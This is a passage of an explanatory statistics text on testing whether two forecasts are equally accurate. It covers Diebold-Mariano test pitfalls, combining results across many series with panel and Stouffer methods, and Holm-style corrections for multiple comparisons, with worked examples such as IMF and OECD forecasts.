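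Naive benchmarks can easily produce strongly correlated loss differentials, so it can be harder to show an advantage over a poor benchmark than over one that is nearly as good as the new model. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple statistical model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the inflation target, over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, the model's average squared error was 0.135 and the constant's was 1.418. But inflation stayed below 2% for years, so the constant's errors were large for long stretches, and the loss differentials in neighbouring quarters had a correlation of 0.86. The periodogram test was significant at the 5% level with *m* equal to 3, 6 or 12, but not with *m* equal to 1 or 2. Coroneo and Iacone distrust the results with large *m*, where false positives are most common.

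None of the variance estimates in this study fixes the problem. Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking the differentials before running the Diebold-Mariano test by plotting them, computing their correlations at several lags and testing for a unit root, the extreme case in which shocks never fade. Diebold also urged users to check the test's assumptions in his 2015 retrospective on its "use and abuse".

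### Accuracy that shifts over time

One model can forecast better in the first half of the test period and the other in the second half. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) shows that the standard test then rejects equal accuracy too rarely. The variance estimate is based on each differential's deviation from a single overall average. If the true average moves from negative to positive, the deviations are mostly negative early on and mostly positive later. This pattern registers as strong correlation and inflates the estimated long-run variance.

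In their simulations, the expected differential moved smoothly from −*a* to +*a*, so the forecasts were equally accurate over the whole period. The random part of the differentials had a standard deviation of 1. With 150 forecasts and a test at the 5% level, the standard test rejected 5.0% of the time when *a* was 0, 1.0% when *a* was 0.3 and 0.1% when *a* was 0.5. The test also lost power. With 75 forecasts, when the expected differential shifted but one forecast was better overall, its power barely rose above 5%.

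The remedy is to measure each differential from a local average, a weighted mean of the differentials around the same date. In the simulations with 150 independent differentials, the modified test rejected between 4.9% and 5.0% of the time for every value of *a*. When accuracy was stable, it lost almost no power.

Harvey and colleagues also compared two forecasts of UK house price growth over 132 quarters. One used past growth in house prices, and the other used changes in the ratio of rents to prices. One quarter ahead, the forecast from past price growth had the lower mean absolute error, with a p-value of 0.211 under the standard test and 0.036 under the modified one. Three quarters ahead, the forecast from the rent ratio had the lower error, with p-values of 0.074 and 0.032. But these p-values are one-sided, in the direction of whichever forecast had the lower error. Doubling them for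 a two-sided test gives 0.072 and 0.064 for the modified test, so neither result is significant at the 5% level.

### Nested and overlapping models

Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. For example, a regression on yesterday's value is nested in a regression on yesterday's value and the temperature. If temperature doesn't help predict the series, its coefficient in the best version of the larger model is zero. Both models then produce identical forecasts, so every differential is zero and the Diebold-Mariano statistic is zero divided by zero. The same happens with overlapping models, which each have their own extra predictors, if none of those predictors help.

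In practice the coefficients are estimated, so small differences remain, but they are only estimation noise. In *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) explain that the statistic may then follow a non-normal distribution or shrink towards zero, depending on how the forecaster estimates the models and the variance. A test with critical values of ±1.96 can reject far too rarely for overlapping models, although it tends to reject too often for clearly different ones.

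Their remedy is to add artificial noise. With $\varepsilon_t$ for independent random draws from the standard normal distribution and $\eta$ for a small number that shrinks as the sample grows, the statistic is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_t \varepsilon_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \varepsilon_t^2}}.$$

The noise is negligible if the models differ clearly, but if they overlap, it dominates both the numerator and denominator, and the ratio follows the standard normal distribution. The user can therefore apply ±1.96 without first deciding whether the models overlap. However, the result depends partly on the random draws. If 100 researchers tested the same pair of overlapping models on the same data, each with their own draws, about five would find a significant difference. Corradi and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several sets of draws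 and rejecting only if every p-value is below the threshold. This protects against false positives but makes the test very conservative for overlapping models and reduces its power for models that nearly overlap.

Separately trained networks rarely produce identical forecasts, so the loss differentials between Large and Small usually have clearly nonzero variance. This holds even though the two might seem nested, since Large has the same design with more parameters and can represent most of what Small can. The risk of near-zero variance is greater when one network is a small extension of the other, such as one with an extra input that training may learn to ignore.

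### Forecasts, methods or models

Economists disagree about what the null hypothesis should refer to. Diebold and Mariano take the two sets of forecasts as given, however the forecasters produced them. In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White argued for comparing forecasting methods, which include the model, the estimation procedure and the amount of training data. Kenneth West's 1996 approach compares the models at their true parameters, the values that unlimited training data would give.

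West's approach and Giacomini and White's can favour different models. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) gives the example of forecasting investment with or without the interest rate. At the true parameters, a model that includes the interest rate can never be worse, because the coefficient on the interest rate can be zero. With a limited sample and a weak effect, the estimated coefficient may be so imprecise that leaving out the interest rate gives better forecasts. West's approach would then favour the larger model, and Giacomini and White's would favour the smaller one.

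Giacomini and White's test re-estimates each model on a moving window of fixed length, so estimation error never disappears. Corradi and colleagues cite a 2020 objection by Yinchu Zhu and Allan Timmermann, who showed that the null hypothesis cannot hold under this scheme unless the data meet a restrictive condition on how long their dependence lasts.

West's approach has to account for the error in the estimated parameters. One unlucky estimate can affect every forecast in the test period, and the variation in the loss differentials does not reveal this. The effect disappears in large samples if the training data vastly outnumber the test data, or if the forecaster trains and evaluates with the same loss. In the second case, the parameters being estimated minimize the expected loss, so small errors in them hardly change it. Otherwise, the correction requires details of the training procedure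 that outsiders often lack.

Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, propose a test that does not need these details. They average the differentials over every short window of consecutive forecasts and take the largest average in absolute value. For a test period of 200 forecasts, each window contains about nine. Within a short window, estimation error is small compared with ordinary noise. The critical value comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random quantities.

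The table shows how often each test rejected a true null hypothesis at the 5% level, with 100 forecasts from models first trained on 200 observations and updated as new data arrived. All the tests used squared error.

| How the models were trained | Diebold-Mariano test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, the same loss as in the evaluation | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| LASSO and ridge regression, which shrink coefficients towards zero | 12.0% | 4.8% |
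| Instrumental variables, a method that does not minimise squared error | 27.6% | 7.1% |

The robust test reduces excess false positives but doesn't always eliminate them. In the instrumental-variable case, with only 50 initial training observations and 300 forecasts, it gave false positives 19% of the time, compared with 45% for the standard test.

The robust test also has a different null hypothesis, that the models are equally accurate at every date. A significant result may therefore come from one short episode and need not identify the better model on average. In a simulation with 400 forecasts in which one model was better only in the last tenth of the period, the robust test detected a difference 25% of the time and the standard test 13%. If one model is better throughout, the standard test has more power. Demetrescu and colleagues applied their robust test to professional forecasts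 of the US economy. The professionals' advantage over simple statistical forecasts came mostly from recessions, and the standard test tended to miss it.

When neural networks are trained from one seed, the Diebold-Mariano test supports a claim only about the forecasts of those two checkpoints. On bus passengers in the running example, Large has a loss of 0.75 and Small 0.80 with seed 1, but Large has 0.81 and Small 0.78 with seed 2. A long test period could make both differences significant, in opposite directions, and both results would be correct. The long-run variance measures how the loss differentials vary over time, not how they would vary if the networks were trained again.

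Neither of the other two interpretations fits a single training run well. Giacomini and White's approach treats the architecture and its training procedure as the method, but their test relies on regular retraining, and a benchmark usually trains each network once. West's approach needs true parameters, but two runs of the same network can end with different parameters and different forecasts, however long the series. The test by Demetrescu and colleagues, which they also suggest for machine-learning forecasts, assumes that a trained model's forecasts approach those of one ideal model as the training data grow. That is hard to justify if changing only the seed changes the forecasts. A claim about the architecture requires training with several seeds and counting each run as a repetition.

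### Choosing a model by significance test

Some forecasters keep the simpler of two models unless the more complex one is significantly better. Costantini and Kunst designed simulations to test whether this improves forecasts. The simplest strategy in their comparison picks the model with the lower squared error over the second half of the sample. Others also require the complex model's advantage to be significant at the 5% level, by the Diebold-Mariano test or a related test. The comparison also includes the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

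They suspected that the added test would favour simple models too strongly. In large samples, choosing the model with the lower error on held-out data already works much like using an information criterion, which penalises complexity. When two models differ by one parameter, AIC chooses the larger one whenever a test at about the 16% level would reject the smaller, a much looser threshold than 5%.

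Their simulations also show why some preference for simpler models can help. They generated series from a model with two parameters and forecast the next value with that model and with a one-parameter simplification. With 50 observations, the simpler model forecast better over a sizeable range of parameter values, even though it was wrong. The range was smaller with 100 observations. The best threshold therefore depends on the sample size, and there is no particular reason to use 5% for prediction.

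Suppose the complex model is better by one standard error of the average loss differential. Picking the model with the lower average loss selects the complex model 84% of the time, while requiring significance at the 5% level selects it only 17% of the time. If the simpler model is better by the same amount, the two rules select the simpler model 84% and 99.8% of the time. Requiring significance makes sense only if wrongly adopting the complex model is much worse than wrongly rejecting it, for example because it is expensive to run.

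### Reading a non-rejection

A failure to reject equal accuracy is easily mistaken for a tie. In the S&P 500 benchmark from the first section, the rule that repeats today's close beat one group of neural networks with a statistic of only 1.35. This gap is 1.35 standard errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −0.45 to 2.45 times the observed gap. The rule's true advantage could be more than twice the observed one, or the networks could be slightly better.

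If the true gap equalled the observed one, a test on the benchmark's 966 trading days would find it significant only 27% of the time. Raising this to 80% would require about 4,150 days, or more than 16 years of trading. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if the rule really was better by that amount. To show that two forecasts are practically equal, a researcher has to decide beforehand which gaps are too small to matter, and the whole confidence interval has to lie within that range.

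## Diebold-Mariano tests across many series

A benchmark usually contains dozens or thousands of series. If Large and Small have each forecast the same dates on *N* series, a researcher can combine the *N* sets of loss differentials into one conclusion in four common ways, which do not all test the same hypothesis.

| Method | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Count the series with a significant difference | The models are equally accurate on every series |
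| Combine the per-series statistics by Stouffer's method | The same, but the method only detects differences that mostly point one way |
| Average the differentials over series at each date and run one test | The models are equally accurate on average, so gains on some series can cancel losses on others |
| Run a panel test | The models are equally accurate on average, or within each of several groups of series |

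### Counting significant results

With 200 series and no true difference on any of them, tests at the 5% level reject equal accuracy on about 10. If the series are independent, chance produces 16 or more rejections in only 4% of studies. Reported percentages therefore need to be compared with the percentage expected by chance, which is 2.5% in each direction for two-sided tests. In the *4Cast Lab* example from the first section, the chosen model was significantly better at twelve steps on 8% of 59 series, or about five, where chance would give one or two.

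More rejections occur by chance if the individual tests reject too often. In the previous section's example of 16 six-step forecasts, a common version of the test at the 10% level rejects a true null hypothesis 25% of the time. Over 200 series, that means about 50 false rejections instead of 20.

Counting rejections also wastes evidence. Suppose Large is better on all 200 series, by half a standard error on each. Each test then has only an 8% chance of rejecting, so the expected count is 16, not far above the 10 expected if the models were equally accurate.

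When there are many series, a small percentage of rejections can look impressive as a count. *Improving forecasting by subsampling seasonal time series* (Li, Petropoulos and Kang, 2021) forecasts parts of the year separately, such as only the first quarters, and averages the results with forecasts from the full series. It evaluates this method on 75,000 series from the Makridakis forecasting competitions. Testing each series at the 5% level would produce about 3,750 rejections even if the method brought no improvement. These competitions also provide only one test window per series, so a Diebold-Mariano test would have no sequence of forecasts at a single horizon to use. Tests that take one number from each series suit such data better.

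In many electricity markets, a daily auction sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day. A forecaster can run a separate Diebold-Mariano test for each hour, or add up the absolute errors over each day and run one joint test on the daily totals. Separate tests are useful because they can show that a model is better only at certain hours, such as the evening peak. The joint test compares the models over the whole day, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide how many significant hours are enough to call one model better.

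### Stouffer's method

Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues used a simple way of combining test statistics in a 1949 study of American soldiers. If $z_i$ is the Diebold-Mariano statistic for series $i$, the combined statistic is

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i.$$

If the models are equally accurate on every series and the series are independent, $Z$ follows the standard normal distribution. In the example of 200 series with an advantage of half a standard error on each, $Z$ is about 0.5 × √200 = 7.1. The same advantage barely changed the number of rejections.

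The formula fails when the series move together. Suppose Large and Small forecast passenger numbers on 12 bus routes in one city, and the 12 statistics average −0.8. Even if none of them is significant alone, $Z$ is −2.77, with a p-value of 0.006. But a rainy day affects all the routes, so if Large handles rain better, it gains on all of them at once. If the statistics have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of $Z$ is $1 + (N-1)r$ instead of 1, the same factor that applied to several differentials from one series. With 12 routes and *r* = 0.3, the factor is 4.3. Dividing $Z$ by √4.3 = 2.07 gives a corrected statistic of −1.34 and a p-value of 0.18.

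Correlation between series also makes the number of rejections less reliable as evidence. If one common shock gives the 200 statistics a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the expected number of false rejections is still 10, but the actual number varies far more from study to study. About 5% of studies would have 30 or more false rejections. If the series were independent, that threshold would be 16.

### The effective number of series

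Dividing *N* by the variance factor gives the **effective number of series**, which corresponds to the effective sample size of a single series:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

| Series | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The effective number of series cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 series carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding 900 more raises the effective number by less than one. Adding dates would help much more, because each new date brings a new common shock.

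Correlation adds less variance when each series is correlated with only a few others. Suppose each series has a correlation of 0.5 with its four nearest neighbours and none with the rest. The average correlation then falls as the benchmark grows, and the variance factor stays at 3. A thousand series therefore give about as much information as 333 independent ones. Econometricians call this weak dependence, as opposed to strong dependence, where common shocks affect a large share of the series.

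The relevant correlation is between the loss differentials, not the series themselves. Two cities' electricity use may rise and fall together even if the gap between two models' errors in one city is unrelated to the gap in the other.

### Averaging over series at each date

A researcher can avoid estimating *r* by averaging the differentials across all series at each date and running one Diebold-Mariano test on the averages. A shock that affects many series makes the averages vary more from date to date, so the test's standard error already accounts for it.

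The table shows this for two-day-ahead forecasts of two series from the running example. The bus differentials are those of the previous section divided by the naive error of 500 passengers, and the hospital differentials are also in units of that series' naive error. Negative numbers favour Large.

| Day | Bus passengers | Hospital admissions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.085 |
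| 2 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.045 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 5 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.085 |
| 6 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.105 |
| 7 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.055 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.025 |

The last column has a mean of −0.035 and a long-run variance of 0.00326, so the standard error of the mean is 0.018 and the statistic is −1.94. Tested separately, the two series give −1.80 and −1.68. Stouffer's method without a correction would combine them into −2.46, which overstates the evidence because the differentials have a long-run correlation of 0.61. Dividing by √1.61 corrects this to −1.93, nearly the same as the test on the averages. The two results would agree exactly if the researcher first divided each series' differentials by the square root of their long-run variance. With only ten days, the small-sample correction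 from the previous section shrinks the statistic from −1.94 to −1.65, for a p-value of 0.13.

### Panel tests

Economists call data on several units over the same dates a panel. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2024), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data*, describe the differential of series *i* at date *t* as

$$d_{it} = \mu_i + \lambda_i f_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the true average differential of series *i*, $f_t$ is a shock common to all series, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly that shock affects series *i*. There can be several common shocks. The remainder $\varepsilon_{it}$ may be correlated between neighbouring series. The null hypothesis of the overall test is that the $\mu_i$ average zero.

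Averaging over many series makes the $\varepsilon_{it}$ cancel, but the common shocks remain unless the $\lambda_i$ average zero. Akgun and colleagues offer tests for three cases: no correlation between series, correlation that fades with distance, and common shocks. Their simplest test for common shocks applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the averages across series at each date.

The simulations used 2,000 panels in each of many settings, with tests at the 5% level. The table shows the false positives when two common shocks affect every series.

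| Series | Dates | Test that ignores correlation | Test on date averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 48% | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 49% | 6% |
| 100 | 10 | 80% | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 5% |

The test that ignores correlation between series gets worse as series are added, and adding dates does not help. The test on date averages needs a reasonable number of dates. When there are few, Akgun and colleagues recommend Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of dates minus one, which brought the false positive rate close to 5% at every panel size they tried. This version requires loss differentials that are uncorrelated over time, as they should be for good one-step forecasts.

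The test on date averages loses some power when there are no common shocks. With 10 series, 100 dates and correlation only between neighbours, it detected a difference 64% of the time, compared with 71% for a test that used the distances between the series.

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, use the same statistic to test the overall hypothesis. They point out that it doesn't require a model of how the series are related, only that correlation fades over time. In their simulations with 50 dates and strongly persistent forecast errors, the test on date averages rejected a true null hypothesis 25–28% of the time.

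Their alternative is to cut the test period into a few blocks, average the differentials over all series and dates within each block, and run an ordinary t-test on the block averages. Each block must be long enough to be nearly independent of the next. In the same simulations, five blocks of ten dates gave 6–7% false positives and ten blocks of five dates gave 11–12%.

### Groups of series

An average over all series can hide differences between groups, such as rich and poor countries, so a researcher may want to test whether two forecasts are equally accurate within each group. Qu and colleagues average the differentials within each group over the whole test period and run a t-test on the group averages. The t-test assumes that the groups are independent. In a simulation with a shock that affected every group, it gave 14–18% false positives with five groups and 27–30% with ten. When the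 researchers used the estimated covariances between groups to remove the correlation, the rate fell to 4–6%.

Akgun and colleagues object that a t-test on group averages cannot detect differences that cancel. If Large is better than Small in one group and worse by the same amount in another, the mean of the group averages is zero. In their simulations of this case, the power of the t-test fell towards zero as the sample grew. Their own test squares the group averages, after allowing for their variances and covariances, so opposite differences do not cancel. Under the null hypothesis, its statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups.

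With ten groups, that test needs many dates because it has to estimate ten long-run variances and 45 covariances. In simulations by Qu and colleagues with 50 dates and moderately persistent errors, it rejected a true null hypothesis in 50–57% of panels with ten groups. With 1,000 dates, the rate was still 10–13%. Using two or three groups chosen in advance is safer than using ten.

### Forecasts by the IMF, the OECD and private economists

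Akgun and colleagues compared next-year growth forecasts from the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. They ran a separate Diebold-Mariano test for each country and found a significant difference at the 10% level in four. The IMF was better for Belgium, Hungary and Luxembourg, and the OECD for Spain. If the two were equally accurate in every country, about three significant results would be expected by chance.

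Across all countries, the OECD's squared error was only 0.009 higher than the IMF's, and the overall test statistic was 0.06 even when the test ignored correlation. The IMF did better for the G7 economies and the OECD did better for the rest, but the group test was not significant. The OECD may have had a slight advantage because it publishes in June, two months after the IMF.

A joint test of equal accuracy in every country is impossible with these data, because it requires inverting a 29-by-29 covariance matrix, which has no inverse when estimated from 19 years.

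*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reports a significant result for groups of countries. An algorithm sorted the countries into two groups by their loss differentials, and the researchers then tested whether accuracy was equal within the groups. This sorting tends to put countries where the IMF happened to do well in one group and the rest in the other, so the test rejects too often and the result is weak evidence.

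Qu and colleagues compared the IMF's forecasts for about 85 countries with those of Consensus Economics, a company that surveys private forecasters. They also compared the IMF's forecasts with those of an autoregressive model, which predicts each year's value from the previous year's. The data run from 1990 to 2019. The table gives the overall statistics for squared error, and positive values favour the IMF.

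| IMF forecast | Growth, against private | Inflation, against private | Growth, against autoregressive | Inflation, against autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, made in spring | 0.98 | 2.08 | 1.45 | 6.56 |
| Next year, made in autumn | 0.49 | 1.83 | 2.45 | 6.63 |
| Current year, made in spring | 0.93 | 3.66 | | |
| Current year, made in autumn | 0.00 | 2.79 | | |

IMF and private forecasts of growth were about equally accurate, but the IMF forecast current-year inflation better. That advantage came from Latin America, the former Soviet states and a combined group of developing countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. For advanced economies, the statistics were slightly negative. The evidence is weaker when the five regions are the units of analysis. For current-year forecasts made in spring, the p-value is 0.08, and it rises to 0.32 after correcting for correlation between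 regions.

The overall statistic can be zero even when there are real differences in accuracy. For current-year growth forecasts made in autumn, the statistic comparing the IMF with private forecasters was 0.00, but a test from *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) found at the 1% level that the IMF was better for at least one country. This test allows for the luck that arises from examining many forecasts.

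One of the strongest-looking results on growth is unreliable. Qu and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for the IMF's next-year growth forecasts against the autoregressive model, based on averages for the periods before, during and after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Their randomisation test flips the signs of the three averages in all eight possible ways and counts how often the total is larger, in absolute value, than the observed one. If all three averages have the same sign, no flip gives a larger total, so the p-value is zero. But if the forecasts are equally accurate, three independent averages have the same sign a quarter of the time. The usual convention also counts ties with the observed total, which gives a p-value of 0.25. The overall tests, with p-values of 0.15 for spring and 0.01 for autumn, are a better guide.

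### When one date is enough

Many benchmarks score each series on a single test window, so there are no date averages to test. The researcher must rely on the variation between series, as in the paired z-test. This works if the differentials are independent or only weakly dependent across series.

Common shocks do not always rule it out. Qu and colleagues describe a case in which the same shock enters both forecasts' errors. Write the errors on series *i* as $\lambda_i f + u_{A,i}$ and $\lambda_i f + u_{B,i}$, where $u_{A,i}$ and $u_{B,i}$ are independent across series and average zero. The difference between the squared errors is

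$$d_i = u_{A,i}^2 - u_{B,i}^2 + 2\lambda_i f\,(u_{A,i} - u_{B,i}).$$

The large term $\lambda_i^2 f^2$ cancels. Given the shock, the remaining terms are independent across series, so a test on one date is valid. In simulations of this case, the test gave 4–5% false positives.

If the shock affects the two forecasts differently, the term $\lambda_i^2(f_A^2 - f_B^2)$ remains and has the same sign on every series. An unexpected heat wave that both models miss by the same amount does little harm to the test. But if only one model mishandles a public holiday, it does worse on nearly all series at once. A thousand series then give a very precise comparison of the models on that holiday, but no information about which is better on other days.

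The date-average test treats the set of series as fixed, so even with many dates, its result applies only to other periods for the same series. The paired test is still needed to generalize to other series in the same period. A claim about new series in new periods needs a standard error that includes variation across both series and periods.

### Volatile series and scaling

A few volatile series can dominate a pooled average. Suppose 99 of 100 independent series have loss differentials with a standard deviation of 1, and the last has a standard deviation of 30. That series contributes 90% of the variance of the average and makes the standard error about three times as large as it would be if all 100 had a standard deviation of 1. The test can then miss a consistent advantage on the other 99.

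Dividing each series' loss differentials by the error of its naive forecast, as MASE does, reduces this problem but changes the null hypothesis from equal total loss for the models to equal total scaled loss. The scaled and unscaled comparisons can favour different models, as they do in the running example.

Stouffer's method divides each average differential by its own standard error, so a series on which Large has a tiny but very steady advantage counts for more than one with a large but erratic advantage. A scale computed from the training history avoids this and is fixed before the test begins. However, a single scale per series doesn't adjust for changes in volatility over time, so a crisis year can still dominate the average.

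The choice of loss also affects how much the volatile series count. Akgun and colleagues compared the IMF's inflation forecasts for 127 countries from 1991 to 2019 with a random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay the same. The random walk had slightly but significantly lower absolute error, mostly because of the years before the financial crisis. It also had lower squared error, but the difference was not significant in the tests that allow for correlation. This is probably because squaring gives enormous weight to a few countries with very high inflation, which makes the average much less precise.

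## Correcting for many comparisons with Holm's procedure

A benchmark with nine models has 36 pairs to compare. If all nine models are equally accurate, a researcher who tests every pair at the 5% level should expect 1.8 false findings on average.

For *m* independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>, or 84% for 36 tests. Pairwise tests are not independent, because each of the nine models takes part in eight of them. A model with a lucky test period tends to win several comparisons at once, so false rejections cluster and the probability of at least one is lower. The last column below gives this probability in a large sample for equally accurate models whose losses are independent and equally variable.

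| Models | Pairs | If the tests were independent | Actual pairwise tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 9 | 36 | 84% | 57% |

The **family** is the set of tests over which a researcher wants to limit false rejections. The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, counted as zero when there are none. If a study rejects 100 null hypotheses and five of them are true, only 5% of its rejections are false, but the study still counts as a family-wise error. The family-wise rate suits a study with a few main claims that must all hold. The false discovery rate suits screening, such as looking for the series on which a new model helps. If every null hypothesis is true, the two rates are equal because every rejection is false.

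### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The oldest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, tests each of *m* hypotheses at the level α/*m*, where α is the family-wise error rate the researcher will accept. It relies on Boole's inequality, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. With five tests and α = 0.05, the researcher rejects a hypothesis only if its p-value is 0.01 or less.

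Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that most of these thresholds are stricter than they need to be. Holm's procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), the next with α/(*m* − 2), and so on, rejecting as long as each p-value is at or below its threshold.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject neither that hypothesis nor any of those after it.

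The same result can be reported as adjusted p-values, which the reader compares directly with α. Write $p_{(i)}$ for the *i*-th smallest p-value. Its adjusted version is

$$\tilde p_{(j)} = \max_{i \le j}\ \min\{1,\ (m-i+1)\,p_{(i)}\}.$$

The maximum ensures that no hypothesis gets a smaller adjusted p-value than one ahead of it in the order.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest *i* for which $p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\alpha$ and rejects the *i* hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Its standard guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

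Suppose a researcher compares a new model with five rivals and obtains the p-values in the first column.

| p-value | Bonferroni (× 5) | Holm's multiplier | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.020 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 0.055 | 4 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| 0.020 | 0.100 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| 0.030 | 0.150 | 2 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| 0.200 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Four of the five p-values are below 0.05 before correction. Bonferroni rejects one hypothesis, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. If the fourth p-value had been 0.022, doubling it would give 0.044, but its adjusted value would still be 0.060 because Holm's procedure would already have stopped at the third.

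### Why Holm's procedure works

Suppose that two of the five null hypotheses are true. By Boole's inequality, the probability that either of them has a p-value of 0.025 or less is at most 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05. Both p-values are therefore above 0.025 in at least 95% of studies.

In one of those studies, when Holm's procedure first reaches a true hypothesis, it has rejected only false ones, and there are at most three of these. At least two hypotheses therefore remain, so the current threshold is at most 0.05/2 = 0.025. The true hypothesis has a larger p-value than that, so the procedure stops without rejecting it. The same argument works for any number of true hypotheses. Boole's inequality holds however the events are related, so the guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests.

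Holm's procedure assumes that each p-value is valid on its own. If a Diebold-Mariano test rejects true null hypotheses too often because the test period is short, or because the researcher treated overlapping windows as independent, the error carries over into the Holm-adjusted results.

Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, with the same guarantee. Holm illustrated the gain with ten independent test statistics that had a standard deviation of 1. Four had a mean of 0, four a mean of 6 and two a mean of 3. The probability of rejecting both hypotheses for the statistics with a mean of 3 was 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's procedure, which had usually rejected the four with a mean of 6 by then and relaxed its threshold. The gain does not extend to confidence intervals, which must still have Bonferroni's width to cover all the true differences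 at once.

Hommel (1988) explained that Holm's procedure results from applying a Bonferroni test to every possible combination of the hypotheses. Hochberg (1988), in *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, used the same thresholds but started from the largest p-value. If two tests both give p-values of 0.04, Hochberg's version rejects both hypotheses at the 0.05 level, while Holm's rejects neither. But Hochberg's version requires conditions on the dependence between tests that Holm's does not.

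In 1986, Juliet Shaffer relaxed Holm's thresholds for families that include all pairs of models. If Small and Large differ, Medium cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. With three models, once the smallest p-value is below 0.05/3, the other two can therefore each be compared with 0.05.

### What belongs in the family

The thresholds depend on the number of tests, so the choice of family can determine whether a difference is significant. The next table shows the results of Holm's procedure on the worked example for four different families.

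| Family | Tests | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three rivals with p-values 0.011, 0.020 and 0.030 | 3 | 3 |
| All five rivals | 5 | 2 |
| Five rivals at two horizons, every p-value at the second above 0.2 | 10 | 1 |
| Five rivals at three horizons, every p-value at the other two above 0.2 | 15 | 0 |

A researcher who chooses the family of tests after seeing the p-values can therefore get almost any answer. A reasonable rule is to include every test that could have supported the same claim on its own. For the claim that a new model beats at least one rival at some horizon, the family contains all 15 tests. The claim that it beats every rival at one particular horizon needs no correction, because all five tests must be significant at the 5% level. In this example that claim still fails, because one of the five p-values is 0.200.

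When a paper proposes one new model, the natural family of tests compares that model with each rival, which gives eight tests for nine models instead of 36. The smallest p-value then has to be at most 0.00625 instead of 0.0014. These tests are correlated because they share the new model, and Holm's procedure does not use this correlation, but the loss of power is small. In Holm's example, which compares nine treatments with one control using four observations per group, the largest t-statistic has to exceed 2.71, against 2.54 for a specialised procedure that uses the correlation.

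Tests of the same forecasts with squared and absolute error are even more closely related, so counting them separately reduces power. Choosing one main loss in advance avoids this. If the claim is about datasets in general, the single test across datasets described earlier replaces a family of separate tests.

Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) chose their families of tests for *MarathonTS* before seeing the results. Their benchmark scores 30 methods of generating long synthetic time series on nine datasets, partly by training models on the synthetic data and testing them on real data. They base their main conclusions on ten confirmatory tests, which they correct together using Holm's procedure. They apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately to each secondary question and use the remaining analyses only to generate hypotheses. They fixed this plan on 21 October 2026, three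 days before the main run. A test that could not be computed would count as a p-value of 1, so that failed computations would not reduce the number of tests in the correction.

Two of the ten tests checked whether the methods differ at all, and both were significant after correction, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.00000014. The first difference came from proprietary methods that the researchers' own company developed. A third test, with a corrected p-value of 0.03, showed that smoothing the joins between generated windows made a downstream forecast worse. Its original p-value of about 0.004 was the third smallest of the ten, so Holm's procedure multiplied it by eight. In a family of 20 tests, it would not have been significant at the 5% level. The researchers called even this result inconclusive, because the effect was smaller than the minimum they had set beforehand. If they had tested every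 pair of methods, Holm's procedure could not have rejected any hypothesis, because nine datasets cannot produce a small enough p-value (a later section explains this limit).

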